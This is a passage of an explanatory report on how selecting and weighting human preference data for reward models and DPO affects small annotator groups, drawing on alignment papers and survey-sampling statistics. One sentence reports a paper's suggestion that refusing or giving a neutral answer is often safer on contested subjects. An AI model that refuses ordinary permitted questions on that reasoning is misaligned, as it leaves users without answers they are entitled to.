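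The religious reply would win only if the minority's labels had more than half the total weight. Each of the minority's 100 labels would have to count more than nine times as much as a secular label, or the developer would have to drop more than 800 of the 900 secular labels. Similarly, *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that there is a minimum distance between the shared reward model and the one that would suit a particular group. This minimum grows with how unusual the group's preferences are, and is proportional to one minus the group's share. Cutting a group from 10% to 5% raises one minus its share only from 0.90 to 0.95.

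### Where keeping the labels changes the answer

The calculation applies to each kind of prompt separately, and a group that is small in the whole dataset can be a majority on the prompts it writes. Suppose 50 pairs concern a religious festival, and members of a 2% group labelled 40 of them. The group's members prefer B and the other ten annotators prefer A, so B wins. If a selection rule keeps all ten A labels but only five of the group's 40, A wins. The mixed clusters of questions in PRISM suggest that such prompts are uncommon.

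Retention also matters when opinion is close to even, because a modest difference in retention can reverse the result. If 520 labels favour B and 480 favour A, a rule that keeps 80% of the B labels and 90% of the A labels leaves 416 for B and 432 for A.

A minority can even determine which response the labels favour if everyone else is indifferent. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, the majority wanted positive film reviews and was nearly indifferent to their length, while the minority wanted short ones and was indifferent to sentiment. One model could satisfy both groups, but a GPT-2 model trained with a single reward wrote very positive reviews without keeping them short. Suppose the minority supplies 20% of the labels and everyone else chooses at random between a long and a short review. The short one gets 60% of the labels, a log-odds gap of 0.4 in its favour. Cutting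 the minority to 10% halves the gap to 0.2, and dropping it removes the preference. The trained model's reviews may not have been short because this signal is weak. By the same reasoning, positive sentiment gets 90% of the labels, a gap of 2.2.

With more than two responses, a minority with less than half the weight can change which one ranks first. Halpern and colleagues show that a reward model that can give each response any score ranks responses by how often each is preferred to a randomly drawn alternative, which voting theorists call the Borda rule. Suppose a third reply to the bereaved users, C, leaves room for both views. The majority ranks the replies A, C, B, and the minority ranks them C, B, A. If the minority is 40% of annotators, A wins 60% of its comparisons and C wins 70%, because everyone prefers C to B. If subsampling cuts the minority to 30%, A wins 70% and C wins 65%. C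 ranks first only if the minority has more than a third of the labels.

None of these scores can measure how strongly people hold their preferences. With one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two answers produces the same data as one evenly split between strong opposing views. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish these populations under certain assumptions. However, random subsampling often leaves at most one comparison per person.

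### Averages that hide a poor fit

A developer who wants to know whether a model reflects a group has to measure how well it fits that group's preferences. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, did this for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on PRISM and on the English part of Community Alignment. For each test pair, they calculated a preference margin, which is the log-probability the model gave the preferred response minus the log-probability it gave the rejected one. They averaged these margins by the annotator's level of education. In both datasets, the education groups with the fewest comparisons tended to have the lowest margins, below the average for the whole dataset.

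That average can weight every comparison equally (a micro average) or every group equally (a macro average). The following numbers are hypothetical.

| Education | Comparisons | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 700 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Secondary school | 250 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Primary school | 50 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Micro average | | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Macro average | | 0.63 | 0.43 |

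When the smallest group's fit collapses, the micro average hardly moves, but the macro average falls by almost a third. The macro average is also much noisier, because it gives a group with 50 comparisons the same weight as one with 700. Imai and colleagues tested on 425 examples per dataset, so a group with 2% of them would have only eight or nine. They did not vary any group's share of the training data, so scarcity may not have caused the poor fit. People with different levels of education may also have differed in what they asked about or how consistently they chose.

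The proposed remedy is MixDPO. Ordinary DPO assumes that everyone's choices are equally sensitive to differences in score, whereas MixDPO learns a range of sensitivities from the data, without group labels. On PRISM, it raised a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model's margins for every demographic group compared, as well as both averages. One version also raised the win rate from 51.1% to 62.3%, although fuller results in the same paper show a rise from 58.7% to 64.0%. On HH-RLHF, that version did worse than DPO.

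The researchers acknowledge that the method models differences in how strongly people prefer an answer, but not in which answer they prefer. In the example of bereaved users, the method's best prediction would still be 90% for the secular reply.

### Changing the mixture and the training method

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), is the most direct test of how the mix of labels in training data affects a model's behaviour. They took multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans and kept those where two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They compared Democrats with Republicans, more educated people with less educated people, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison, they made 11 training sets with the same questions and number of examples, changing only the share of examples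 that carried the first group's answer, from 0% to 100%.

Three models were trained on these sets using five procedures. Every procedure began with supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate the given answers. Some added DPO, with one group's answer as the preferred response and the other's as the rejected one. Some added GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes eight answers and training favours those that score above the average of the eight. The training sets were balanced except in the last stage.

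Liu and colleagues counted how often each model's answers matched each group's, leaving out answers that matched neither. Their amplification score is how many percentage points more lopsided this split was than the split in the training data. The table shows their scores averaged over the three models and three comparisons, for mixtures between 10% and 90%.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | New questions |
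|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | +15 | −5 |
| Supervised, DPO | +17 | −7 |
| Supervised, GRPO | +9 | −8 |
| Supervised, DPO, GRPO | +4 | −10 |
| Supervised, GRPO, DPO | +13 | −9 |

The smaller group supplied 25% of the examples on average over these mixtures, so the highest possible score is 25. A score of 17 means the model took the smaller group's side on about 8% of covered questions. Amplification occurred in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, comparison and path. Some of it follows from counting only each model's top answer, because a model that has learned a 70/30 split perfectly will still put the majority's answer first. Using the full probabilities instead reduced amplification on every path but did not eliminate it. Amplification mostly disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

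On new questions, the models' leanings changed with the mixture mainly when it was between 30% and 70%. This fits the calculation for a single reward model, in which how much of a group's data is kept matters most when opinion is almost evenly split.

The study also found that equal shares of the data don't guarantee equal influence. The researchers first gave a Llama model a preference for one party through supervised training, then trained it again on new mixtures. A second round of supervised training on roughly balanced data removed the preference. DPO on balanced data left it almost unchanged, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach an even split. With DPO followed by GRPO, four of the 11 Llama versions and eight of the 11 versions of another model, OLMo, never reached an even split, whatever mixture the researchers used in the last stage.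 A model may therefore still favor one group because of earlier training, even if its developer balances the preference data.

These pairs came from survey answers and each group's most common view, so they lack the differences in style and quality that real pairs have.

### One group at a time

In a 2026 AAAI paper, Ali and colleagues trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. All the participants rated answers from the same pool, so differences between the models should come mainly from the raters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers for toxicity or emotional awareness.

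Averaged over seven models, training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores 3.5 percentage points lower than training on men's. Emotional awareness was 4.9 points higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 4.6 points higher with White participants' than with Black participants'. These differences are small but statistically significant. For comparison, training on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by 24 points.

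Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did. Training on higher ratings probably changes a model less, which would explain the lower scores of the models trained on these groups' data. GPT-4o-mini scored every model by the same standard, and nobody asked the groups which model they preferred, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a group would like its model less. The result shows that a model can learn a group's preferences when that group supplies all the data, but not how much of those preferences would remain after mixing in other groups' data.

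As reported earlier, keeping every rating worked better than using the majority's, but probably not mainly because it provides more labels. Averaging gives one label per answer, as majority voting does, but it reduced toxicity by 23 points rather than 16, almost as much as keeping every rating. Unlike a majority vote, an average changes when one person dissents. However, some answers had no majority and may have been dropped from the majority-vote version. Keeping only unanimous answers reduced toxicity by 4 points.

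Choosing a single best answer can also discard answers that most people accept. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to judge three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three people. The paper gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

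But participants accepted 65% of all answers. If every participant had the same 65% chance of accepting any answer, about 80% of prompts would meet this condition, so the 79% is not evidence of distinct cultural views. People who find both answers acceptable also lose little when a model gives only one.

### Training for the worst-off group

Several methods try to separate a group's influence from its size. Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF learns several reward functions instead of one, alternating between sorting the feedback into groups and refitting a reward function for each group. It then trains one language model to maximize the average reward of the group where it is lowest.

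Suppose users value the reply they prefer at 1 and the other at 0. If the secular and religious replies are the only options, this method can do no better than give each reply half the time, which is the limit described earlier for a model that can't tell who is asking. If a compromise is worth 0.7 to both groups, the model should always give the compromise. The result is the same whether the religious group makes up 10% of annotators or 1%, as long as the developer can estimate that group's reward function.

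Keeping a group's data matters for methods that model groups separately. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) points out that the group with the lowest reward may also have the fewest labels, and proposes letting the groups' reward models share what they learn. *PAFO* (2026) trains a reward model on everyone's data, then trains it further on each minority's data to produce a specialised version. The second step is impossible if the developer has already dropped those data.

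Deciding who is worst off is also difficult. Comparisons measure only differences between responses, so a developer could add five points to all of one group's reward scores without changing how well they fit the group's labels. Doing so could change which group has the lowest reward, so the developer has to choose a common zero point. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* describes another approach, which minimizes the prediction error for the worst-predicted group. This avoids choosing a zero point, but a group whose members choose inconsistently will always be hard to predict and could dominate training for that reason.

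### Several reward functions instead of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes learning a small set of weighted reward functions without identifying groups. For each pair of responses, A and B, the total weight of the functions that prefer A should match the share of annotators who prefer A. If annotators split 90/10, one function with weight 0.9 could prefer A and another with weight 0.1 could prefer B. Each function then produces its own version of the language model.

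The researchers measure the squared difference between the two shares, averaged over pairs. On a 60/40 split, a single function that always sides with the majority has an error of 0.4², or 0.16. Two equally weighted functions that disagree have an error of 0.1², or 0.01. The researchers prove that the number of functions needed depends on the error a developer will accept, not on the number of annotators. A simple version of the argument is to draw *k* annotators at random and use each one's true preferences as a function. The expected error is then at most 1/(4*k*), so 25 functions are enough for an error of 0.01.

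A small group can still be missing from such a set. A random draw of 25 annotators has a 60% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. Leaving the group out adds an error of only about 0.0004 (0.02²), even on pairs where its members disagree with everyone else. The researchers also show that a developer can remove functions that disagree unusually often with the population without losing much calibration. Removing them protects against extreme views, but it could also exclude a minority that differs from the majority on many subjects.

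Researchers trained sets of eight functions on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Two to four functions were enough to beat the lowest error possible for a single function that always chooses one side. However, this comparison ignores that an ordinary reward model can also predict a 60/40 split as a probability. The main advantage of a set is that each function represents a consistent point of view.

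### One model still has to answer

All these methods face the objection that a deployed model must still give the user an answer. If it can't tell who is asking, better information about the split doesn't remove the conflict. Always giving the secular reply satisfies the 90% of users who are secular and none of the religious ones. Choosing at random in proportion to the split satisfies secular users 90% of the time and religious users 10% of the time, which lowers the overall figure to 82%. *MaxMin-RLHF* would satisfy each group half the time, lowering the overall figure to 50%, unless an acceptable compromise exists.

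Dropping the reward score doesn't help either. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to win comparisons against any other model's answers. When one response beats every other in a majority vote, a model trained ideally by this method always gives that response, even if the majority is only 51%.

The paper on pairwise calibration suggests that, instead of choosing one answer, a system can show several, combine them, or let users pick the version that suits them. Showing several answers takes more of the user's time, combining them requires a compromise that people accept, and letting users pick requires them to say what they want. For highly contested subjects, the paper suggests that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the population's split.

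How much this would help depends on how often users really want different things. The most popular model in PRISM won only 45% of the time, but participants liked a model adapted to their own ratings only slightly better than one trained on everyone's.

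## How do survey statisticians protect small groups?

Survey statisticians have studied for about a century how a few hundred people can represent millions. Their methods let a researcher decide how many members of a small group to include and calculate how precisely the sample measures that group, but they can't settle which answer a model should give when groups disagree. Molefe and Clark (2015), in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, call a group small when its part of the sample is too small for a precise estimate. Whether a group counts as small therefore depends partly on how the sample is designed.

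### Sampling each group separately

In stratified sampling, the researcher divides the population into non-overlapping groups, or strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose a city has 100,000 adults, with 90,000 in group A, 8,000 in group B and 2,000 in group C, and a researcher plans to interview 1,000 of them. A simple random sample would include about 20 members of C, but the number would vary by chance, as it did for the 2% group of annotators earlier. A stratified sample can include exactly 20, or any other number the researcher chooses.

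The British statistician A. L. Bowley had considered only samples in which each stratum has the same share as in the population. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, argued that this restriction was unnecessary. The researcher can estimate the overall average without bias however many people are sampled from each stratum, provided every stratum has at least one. To do this, the researcher multiplies each stratum's sample average by the stratum's share of the population, then adds the results. If 40% of A, 50% of B and 80% of C support a proposal, overall support is 0.9 × 40% + 0.08 × 50% + 0.02 × 80% = 41.6%.

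Stratification also makes the overall estimate more precise, because the groups' shares of the sample no longer vary by chance. In this example, it reduces the variance by only about 1.5%. The important change for group C is that statisticians choose its sample size.

### Four ways to divide 1,000 interviews

*Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* (Keto and Pahkinen, 2017) gives the standard formulas. *N*<sub>*h*</sub> is the number of people in stratum *h*, and *S*<sub>*h*</sub> is the standard deviation of their answers, which measures how much the answers vary. The table assumes that *S*<sub>*h*</sub> is the same for all three groups.

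| Allocation | Interviews in proportion to | A, B and C | 95% margin for C | Worth for the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | *N*<sub>*h*</sub> | 900, 80, 20 | 22 points | 1,000 random draws |
| Neyman | *N*<sub>*h*</sub>*S*<sub>*h*</sub> | 900, 80, 20 | 22 points | 1,000 random draws |
| Power (square root) | √*N*<sub>*h*</sub> | 691, 206, 103 | 10 points | 830 random draws |
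| Equal | the same for all | 333, 333, 333 | 5 points | 410 random draws |

The last column gives the size of a simple random sample that would estimate the overall average equally well. The margins are for a question that divides the group evenly.

Power allocation, which the statistician Bankier proposed in 1988, divides interviews in proportion to each group's size raised to a power, usually between 0 and 1. A power of 1 gives proportional allocation, 0 gives equal allocation, and 0.5 gives the square roots in the table. The square roots of 90, 8 and 2 are 9.49, 2.83 and 1.41, which total 13.73, so C gets 1.41/13.73, or 10.3% of the interviews. Bankier's full formula also multiplies each group's result by its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average), so a group gets more interviews if its answers vary widely relative to their average.

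Square-root allocation takes 209 interviews from A, but A's margin grows only from 3.3 to 3.7 points, while C's shrinks by more than half. A margin shrinks with the square root of the number of interviews, so the first hundred interviews in a group reduce it far more than the ninth hundred. Equal allocation shifts many more interviews to the small groups, and the margin for the overall average rises from 3.1 to 4.9 points.

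Equal allocation makes more sense when the aim is to compare groups. The margin of error for the difference between A and C is about 22 points under proportional allocation, 10 under square-root allocation and 8 under equal allocation. Most of the improvement comes from switching from proportional to square-root allocation.

No formula can determine how much precision for A is worth giving up for C. Molefe and Clark describe an approach by the statistician Longford that makes this judgement explicit. It weights the error in each area by the area's population raised to a power between 0 and 2. When the power is 0, an error for a village counts as much as an equal error for a city.

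### Why Neyman allocation does little for small groups

Neyman allocation minimises the error in the overall average. If *W*<sub>*h*</sub> is a stratum's share of a large population and *n*<sub>*h*</sub> its number of interviews, the variance of that average is the sum over all strata of

*W*<sub>*h*</sub>²*S*<sub>*h*</sub>²/*n*<sub>*h*</sub>

One more interview in a stratum lowers the variance by about *W*<sub>*h*</sub>²*S*<sub>*h*</sub>²/*n*<sub>*h*</sub>². Moving an interview to a stratum where this reduction is larger improves the estimate, so the best allocation makes the reduction equal across strata, which happens when *n*<sub>*h*</sub> is proportional to *W*<sub>*h*</sub>*S*<sub>*h*</sub>. Under square-root allocation, one more interview in A would lower the variance of the overall average 45 times as much as one more in C. A researcher who cares only about that average would therefore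 move C's extra interviews back to A.

C gains from Neyman allocation only if its members' answers vary more than everyone else's. For a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share answering yes, so it can't exceed 0.5. If A and B are evenly divided and 90% of C give the same answer, C gets 12 interviews, fewer than its proportional share. If C is evenly divided and 90% of A and B give the same answer, C gets 33. To reach the 103 interviews of square-root allocation, C would need a standard deviation 5.6 times everyone else's, which is possible only if more than 99% of everyone else give the same answer.

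Keto and Pahkinen's data show the same problem. They planned samples of 112 from 9,815 apartments for sale in 14 Finnish districts. Prices would be unknown before sampling, so they used variation in floor area in place of variation in price. Neyman allocation gave two apartments to each of the two smallest districts and 16 to Helsinki, where floor areas varied most. Power allocation gave the two smallest six and four.

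Neyman warned that an adjustment based on a wrong guess about variability can be worse than proportional allocation. He recommended proportional allocation when nobody knows in advance what questions the sample will have to answer. But he was reluctant to drop strata where people of interest were a small share of the population. Discussing a survey of Polish workers, he pointed out that areas where only 5% of people were workers could contain as many workers in total as areas where 60% were, and that the workers' family conditions could be very different in the two kinds of area.

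### Weighting the sample back

Once a researcher oversamples C, the unweighted average of the answers is wrong for the city. With the levels of support given earlier, 46.2% of the square-root sample would support the proposal, compared with 41.6% of the population.

The correction is to weight each respondent by the inverse of their chance of selection. Haziza and Beaumont call this the design weight in *Construction of Weights in Surveys*, and it is the number of people the respondent represents. The sample includes 103 of C's 2,000 members, so each member had a 5.15% chance of selection and each respondent from C gets a weight of 19.4. Each respondent from A gets a weight of 130.

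Berger and Tillé (2009) write the resulting estimate of a population total, which Horvitz and Thompson introduced in 1952, as the sum over the sample of

*y*<sub>*k*</sub>/π<sub>*k*</sub>

where *y*<sub>*k*</sub> is person *k*'s answer and π<sub>*k*</sub> is that person's chance of selection. A person contributes *y*<sub>*k*</sub>/π<sub>*k*</sub> with probability π<sub>*k*</sub> and nothing otherwise, so their average contribution over all possible samples is exactly *y*<sub>*k*</sub>. Adding these up gives the true total. The argument assumes nothing about people's opinions, but the researcher must know the chance of selection for everyone in the sample, and nobody in the population can have a chance of zero.

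Unequal weights make the overall estimate less precise. The survey statistician Kish gave a simple approximation, which Little and Vartivarian, in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, quote: the variance rises by the squared coefficient of variation of the weights. The design effect, which earlier measured the loss from collecting many labels from one annotator, is then

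1 + (standard deviation of the weights/average weight)²

The design effect for the square-root sample is 1.21, and 1,000/1.21 gives the 830 random draws in the table. Under equal allocation, the design effect is 2.45, which gives about 410.

Kish's formula assumes that answers vary about equally across the sample. Little and Vartivarian, who study weights that correct for people who don't respond, add that the formula works well only when the groups used to set the weights are only weakly related to the answers. The formula also ignores the bias that weighting removes. In the example, weighting removes an error of 4.6 points, while the margin of error for the overall average is only 0.3 points wider than under proportional allocation. Weighting doesn't make the estimate for C alone less precise, because all 103 of its members have the same weight.

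### A group with no chance of selection

If nobody in C can enter the sample, weighting can't correct for their absence, because a person's weight is the inverse of their chance of selection and zero has no inverse. Suppose the survey is online and none of C's members use the internet. The researcher can learn that 40.8% of A and B together support the proposal. That puts the city's support between 40% and 42%, but C's own support could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

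The researcher could assume that C thinks like A and B, but can't test this with the data. Kalton and Anderson (1986), in *Sampling Rare Populations*, discuss a milder version, in which researchers survey a minority only in the areas where most of its members live. They accept this if very few members live elsewhere and those few are not too different from the rest. They also warn that the records used to choose the areas are usually out of date, so the excluded share may have grown.

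### Quotas and typical members

A quota sample also sets how many people to recruit from each group, but the interviewer may choose anyone in the group. Some people are much easier to recruit than others, and nobody knows by how much, so the researcher can't calculate inverse-probability weights.

Suppose an interviewer needs 20 members of C and finds them at a community centre that half the group attends. If 95% of those who attend support the proposal and 65% of the others do, the quota sample will show support of about 95%, although support in the whole group is 80%. Raising the quota to 200 would narrow the margin of error to about 3 points, but the estimate would still be about 95%. Quota sampling works only if the people who are easy to reach think like the rest of their group.

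Neyman examined a related method, purposive selection, in which researchers choose units so that the sample's averages match known population averages. The Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani had used it to keep 29 of 214 districts from the 1921 census, aiming to match the country on seven characteristics. The sample matched Italy's averages on those seven but often not on others. It matched the spread of values even less well, including for the seven.

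The method assumes a straight-line relationship between the characteristics used for matching and whatever the researcher wants to estimate. When Neyman plotted average income against birth rate for the Italian districts, the relationship was far from straight.

He also objected to a farm survey in Bulgaria that took 2% of the villages in each of 28 strata and favoured villages that resembled their stratum as a whole. Such a sample would understate how much villages differ. The same thing happens when a recruiter looks for typical members of a small group, because the recruiter fills the group's quota but leaves out the minorities within it.

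Statisticians can fill quotas by random selection instead of letting interviewers choose who represents each group. *Some Stratified Sampling Plans in Replicated Designs* (1959) includes a plan in which they set the number of units for each stratum in advance, then draw units at random and classify them only until every quota is full.

### Finding people who are on no list

Stratified sampling requires the researcher to know who belongs to each group before drawing the sample. In *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* (2009), Kalton describes oversampling as fairly straightforward when the list used for sampling shows who belongs to the group, and as a major challenge when it doesn't. Without such a list, finding 103 members of a 2% group would mean checking about 5,150 people.

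Two-phase sampling reduces the cost of finding members of a small group. The researcher gives a large sample a cheap, imperfect test, then gives an expensive one mainly to those who seem likely to belong. Kalton and Anderson describe a survey of neurological disorders in a rural American county that used a household questionnaire to identify the people a neurologist should examine.

Suppose 200 people in a population of 10,000 belong to a small group. A $2 questionnaire can identify likely members, and an $80 examination can determine who belongs. The questionnaire flags 180 of the members and 490 other people by mistake. Screening everybody and examining the 670 people flagged costs $73,600. Finding 180 members through examinations alone would take about 9,000 of them and cost $720,000.

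False alarms cost money, but missed members are a bigger problem. The 20 members whom the questionnaire missed have no chance of reaching the second phase, and they may differ from the others in the way that made them hard to detect. The researcher can fix this by also examining one in 20 of the 9,330 people who weren't flagged. That adds about $37,000 and finds one missed member on average, who gets a weight of 20. Because that one weight is so large, Kish's formula gives the 181 members the same precision as only about 69 equally weighted ones. The researcher has to choose between an unknown bias and a large loss of precision.

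Kalton and Anderson quote two rules from the statistician Deming for when screening is worthwhile. The second phase should cost at least six times as much per person as the first, and preferably 40 times or more. The share of missed members should be less than a quarter of the group's share of the population, which for a 2% group means less than 0.5%. In the example it is about 0.2%. Researchers can keep it low by screening generously. To study women aged 15 to 45, for instance, they could first accept a wider age range in case some ages were slightly wrong.

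Errors accumulate when several traits define a group. If membership depends on four questions and people answer each correctly 95% of the time, only 81% of members will be correctly identified. The contact method can also exclude people before any questions are asked. For example, American telephone samples in the early 1980s under-represented deaf people.

If a group is concentrated in certain areas, researchers can sample those areas more heavily. Kalton and Anderson calculated the benefit for a group that makes up 5% of the population, when one area contains 10% of the population. The table shows how much oversampling that area at the best rate reduces the variance of the group's estimated average, compared with an equally costly survey that samples all areas at the same rate.

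| Share of the group living in the area | Best sampling rate, relative to elsewhere | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 times | 2% |
| 40% | 2.4 times | 13% |
| 60% | 3.7 times | 29% |
| 80% | 6 times | 50% |

These figures assume that interviewing a member costs no more than ruling out a non-member. If an interview costs ten times as much, the 50% falls to 24%. Oversampling by area therefore helps a group that lives mostly in one place but does little for one whose members are scattered.

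Researchers can also ask people whether their relatives belong to the group. Someone whose siblings live in three other households then has four chances of entering the sample instead of one, and gets a correspondingly smaller weight. This finds more members of the group per interview, but it works only if people know the answer. Kalton and Anderson also question whether it is ethical to learn from a sibling that somebody has cancer.

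### Borrowing strength from similar groups

Sometimes the sample from a group remains too small whatever the researcher does. Small-area estimation combines the group's own answers with a prediction based on other groups. Statisticians say that the estimate "borrows strength" from those groups. In a simple version, the estimate is

γ × (the group's own average) + (1 − γ) × (the prediction)

with γ = σ<sub>*v*</sub>²/(σ<sub>*v*</sub>² + σ<sub>*e*</sub>²/*n*). Here σ<sub>*v*</sub> measures how far groups typically differ from their predictions, σ<sub>*e*</sub> measures how much people vary within a group, and *n* is the number of people sampled from the group. The more people in the group's sample, the more its own average counts.

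Suppose groups typically differ from their predictions by 10 percentage points and σ<sub>*e*</sub> is 0.5. With 20 interviews, γ is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.25/20), or 0.44. For a typical group, borrowing strength reduces the margin from 22 points to about 15 with the same 20 interviews.

Group C isn't typical, however. Its true support for the proposal is 80%. Suppose the prediction from similar groups is 50%. The table shows what the method would estimate on average.

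| Interviews with C | Weight on C's own answers | Average estimate of C's support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 20 | 44% | 63% |
| 103 | 80% | 74% |

The method assumes that the prediction is roughly right for every group, and it pulls a distinctive group's estimate towards those of the other groups. The fewer members a group has in the sample, the more its estimate depends on data from everyone else.

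Keto and Pahkinen estimated total apartment prices in each district of a Finnish dataset from small samples, using the known floor area of every apartment. They compared eight ways of allocating the sample among districts. The allocation with the lowest average error across districts took no apartments from the two smallest. Its typical errors there were 8% and 7%, lower than under any other allocation, including one that sampled 20 apartments in the smallest district. Predictions from the other districts worked well because average prices and floor areas in both small districts were close to those in the whole dataset.

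In Helsinki, where the average price was more than three times the overall average, the same allocation sampled seven apartments and had a typical error of 23%. Neyman allocation sampled 16 and reduced the error to 14%. A researcher who sampled nothing from a small district as unusual as Helsinki would have no local prices to check their estimate against.

Molefe (2022) reports that in several studies, the best design for small-area estimation sometimes sampled no one from the smallest areas. The studies also found that simpler designs, which sample at least some people from every area, were nearly as accurate. A researcher therefore loses little accuracy by including every group, and gains some evidence on whether the prediction for each group fits.

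## Can survey designs be used to choose preference data?

A developer who knows which group each preference pair comes from can decide in advance how many of that group's pairs to keep, much as a survey statistician decides how many of a group's members to interview. Researchers have used parts of this survey design to choose training data, but no published study appears to have tested the whole design on human preference data. The case for it therefore rests on calculation and tests of separate parts.

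### Quotas first, scores second

The design has five steps:

1. Divide the pairs into strata, such as groups of annotators, cultural contexts or harm categories.
2. Set a minimum number of pairs for each stratum, using an allocation rule such as the square-root rule.
3. Apply the selection score only within strata, so that each pair competes with others from its own stratum.
4. Record every pair's chance of selection.
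5. Compare each group's retention rate with the rate that random selection would give.

*ToolRM* (2025), a paper on reward models that judge how language models use software tools, describes a working version of the first three steps. Its developers grouped pairs by source and by how strongly one response was preferred, dividing preference strength into ten bands. They kept every pair in the smallest group, divided the remaining places as evenly as they could among the other groups, and took the most complex tasks from each. These groups are based on traits of the data, not the annotators, but the same procedure would work with any recorded trait.

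The third step can undo much of the protection. Suppose a developer will train on 5,000 of 50,000 pairs, and a small group of annotators labelled 1,000 of the 50,000. On 100 of those 1,000, the group preferred the response that a general reward model scores lower. On every other pair, the model's ranking matches the annotator's, and the group's margins cover the same range as everyone else's.

| How the developer selects | Group's pairs kept | Dissenting labels among them |
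|---|---|---|
| Random, no quota | about 100 | about 10 |
| Largest margins, no quota | about 90 | 0 |
| Quota of 400, largest margins within the group | 400 | 0 |
| Quota of 400, random within the group | 400 | about 40 |
| Quota of 400, of which 40 for dissenting labels | 400 | 40 |

A quota of four times the group's share does not help keep the labels that make the group distinctive, because the score also ranks those labels last within the group. Random selection within strata avoids this problem, as in DRoP.

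Another solution is to use the score to define strata instead of ranking pairs by it. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) used this design to estimate how often people prefer a model's answers. Items with similar automatic scores were placed in the same stratum, people labeled a random sample from every stratum, and the results were weighted to represent the full pool. The scores guided the sampling, but only human labels entered the averages. Applied to training data, this design would keep some pairs with negative margins, including some mistakes.

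Comparing scores within strata does solve a simpler problem. *ResponseRank* compares one annotator's response times only across texts of similar length, so that extra reading time isn't mistaken for a weak preference. Comparing within strata would not stop a label from being dropped because it contradicts the scoring model.

### Too many strata, or no labels to build them from

Each added trait multiplies the number of combinations, leaving fewer respondents in each. Agarwal and colleagues chose their 100 respondents per country using two sexes, four age bands and three levels of education. That makes 24 combinations, with about four people in each on average. Adding four religious categories would make 96 combinations, with an average of about one person in each.

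Researchers often merge the smallest strata. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), for example, sampled 500 people from a survey panel and merged any stratum with fewer than five eligible people into the nearest compatible one. This is practical, but it leaves the smallest groups without their own quotas. A developer could instead set a minimum for each trait separately. With the traits above, this takes 13 minimums instead of 96, but a combination such as older women of one religion could still end up empty.

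Many developers have no group labels or don't publish them. Xu, Santosh and Plank compare building a preference dataset to conducting a survey. They cite an analysis that found almost no reporting of annotators' backgrounds for major models after 2022, and they recommend recruiting with stratified quotas and recording backgrounds so that developers can balance assignments and correct the data later. But some annotators will not want to reveal their religion or a disability, and someone who is the only member of a stratum, like PRISM's one participant born in Nepal, can be identified.

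A developer who has only anonymous annotator numbers can still protect groups, though less strongly. If 1,000 annotators labelled 50 pairs each, the developer can keep five random pairs from every annotator. Every group then keeps exactly 10% of its pairs, including groups that the dataset doesn't record. This method can't raise a group above its original share, and if the developer picks each person's five pairs by margin instead of at random, the dissenting labels disappear again.

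### Checking retention against chance

Selecting only the highest-scoring pairs gives each pair a selection probability of one or zero, so the developer can't use weights to recover what the discarded pairs contained. Selecting some pairs at random fixes this. In a stratum of 1,000 pairs with 100 places, the developer could keep the 50 highest-scoring pairs and draw another 50 at random from the other 950. Each randomly drawn pair then represents 19 pairs. Reserving places for high-scoring pairs reduces precision, however. By Kish's formula, the 100 pairs estimate the whole stratum's preferences about as precisely as 55 pairs drawn by simple random sampling.

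The developer also has to count each group's dissenting labels separately in the retention audit, because a group can keep enough pairs to pass and still lose all of these labels. In the earlier example, a random 10% of the data would contain between 82 and 118 of the small group's pairs in about 95% of draws. Selecting the largest margins leaves about 90 of the group's pairs, which is within that range, but none of its 100 dissenting labels. Random selection would leave about ten of those labels, and would lose all of them in fewer than one in 30,000 draws.

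An audit can't show much about very small groups. A group with 20 pairs has a 12% chance of losing all of them in a random tenth of the data, so even a total loss is weak evidence against the selection rule. A group needs at least 29 pairs for that chance to fall below 5%. If a developer audits 100 groups, about five will fall outside their 95% range by chance.

A rule can also look biased against a group because of a few members' habits. Suppose five of the 20 members like short answers, and the rule drops all their pairs for that reason. The group would keep about 75 pairs, fewer than chance would explain, even if group membership had no effect on which pairs were dropped. The developer can check this by drawing thousands of random sets of 20 annotators from the whole dataset and counting how often they lose at least as many pairs. Passing all these checks would show that the pairs are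 in the training data, but not that they influence the model.

### Do weights still matter in large neural networks?

If only 20 of a group's pairs remain, the developer could give each one five times the normal weight in training. The 20 pairs would then have the total weight of 100 but contain no more information than before. The margin of error for the group's preference would still be about 22 percentage points, compared with 10 for 100 independent pairs. Weighting also increases the effect of mistakes. If only two of the 20 pairs concern a contested subject and one label in ten is wrong by accident, there is a 19% chance that at least one of those two labels is wrong, and each wrong label would count as five.

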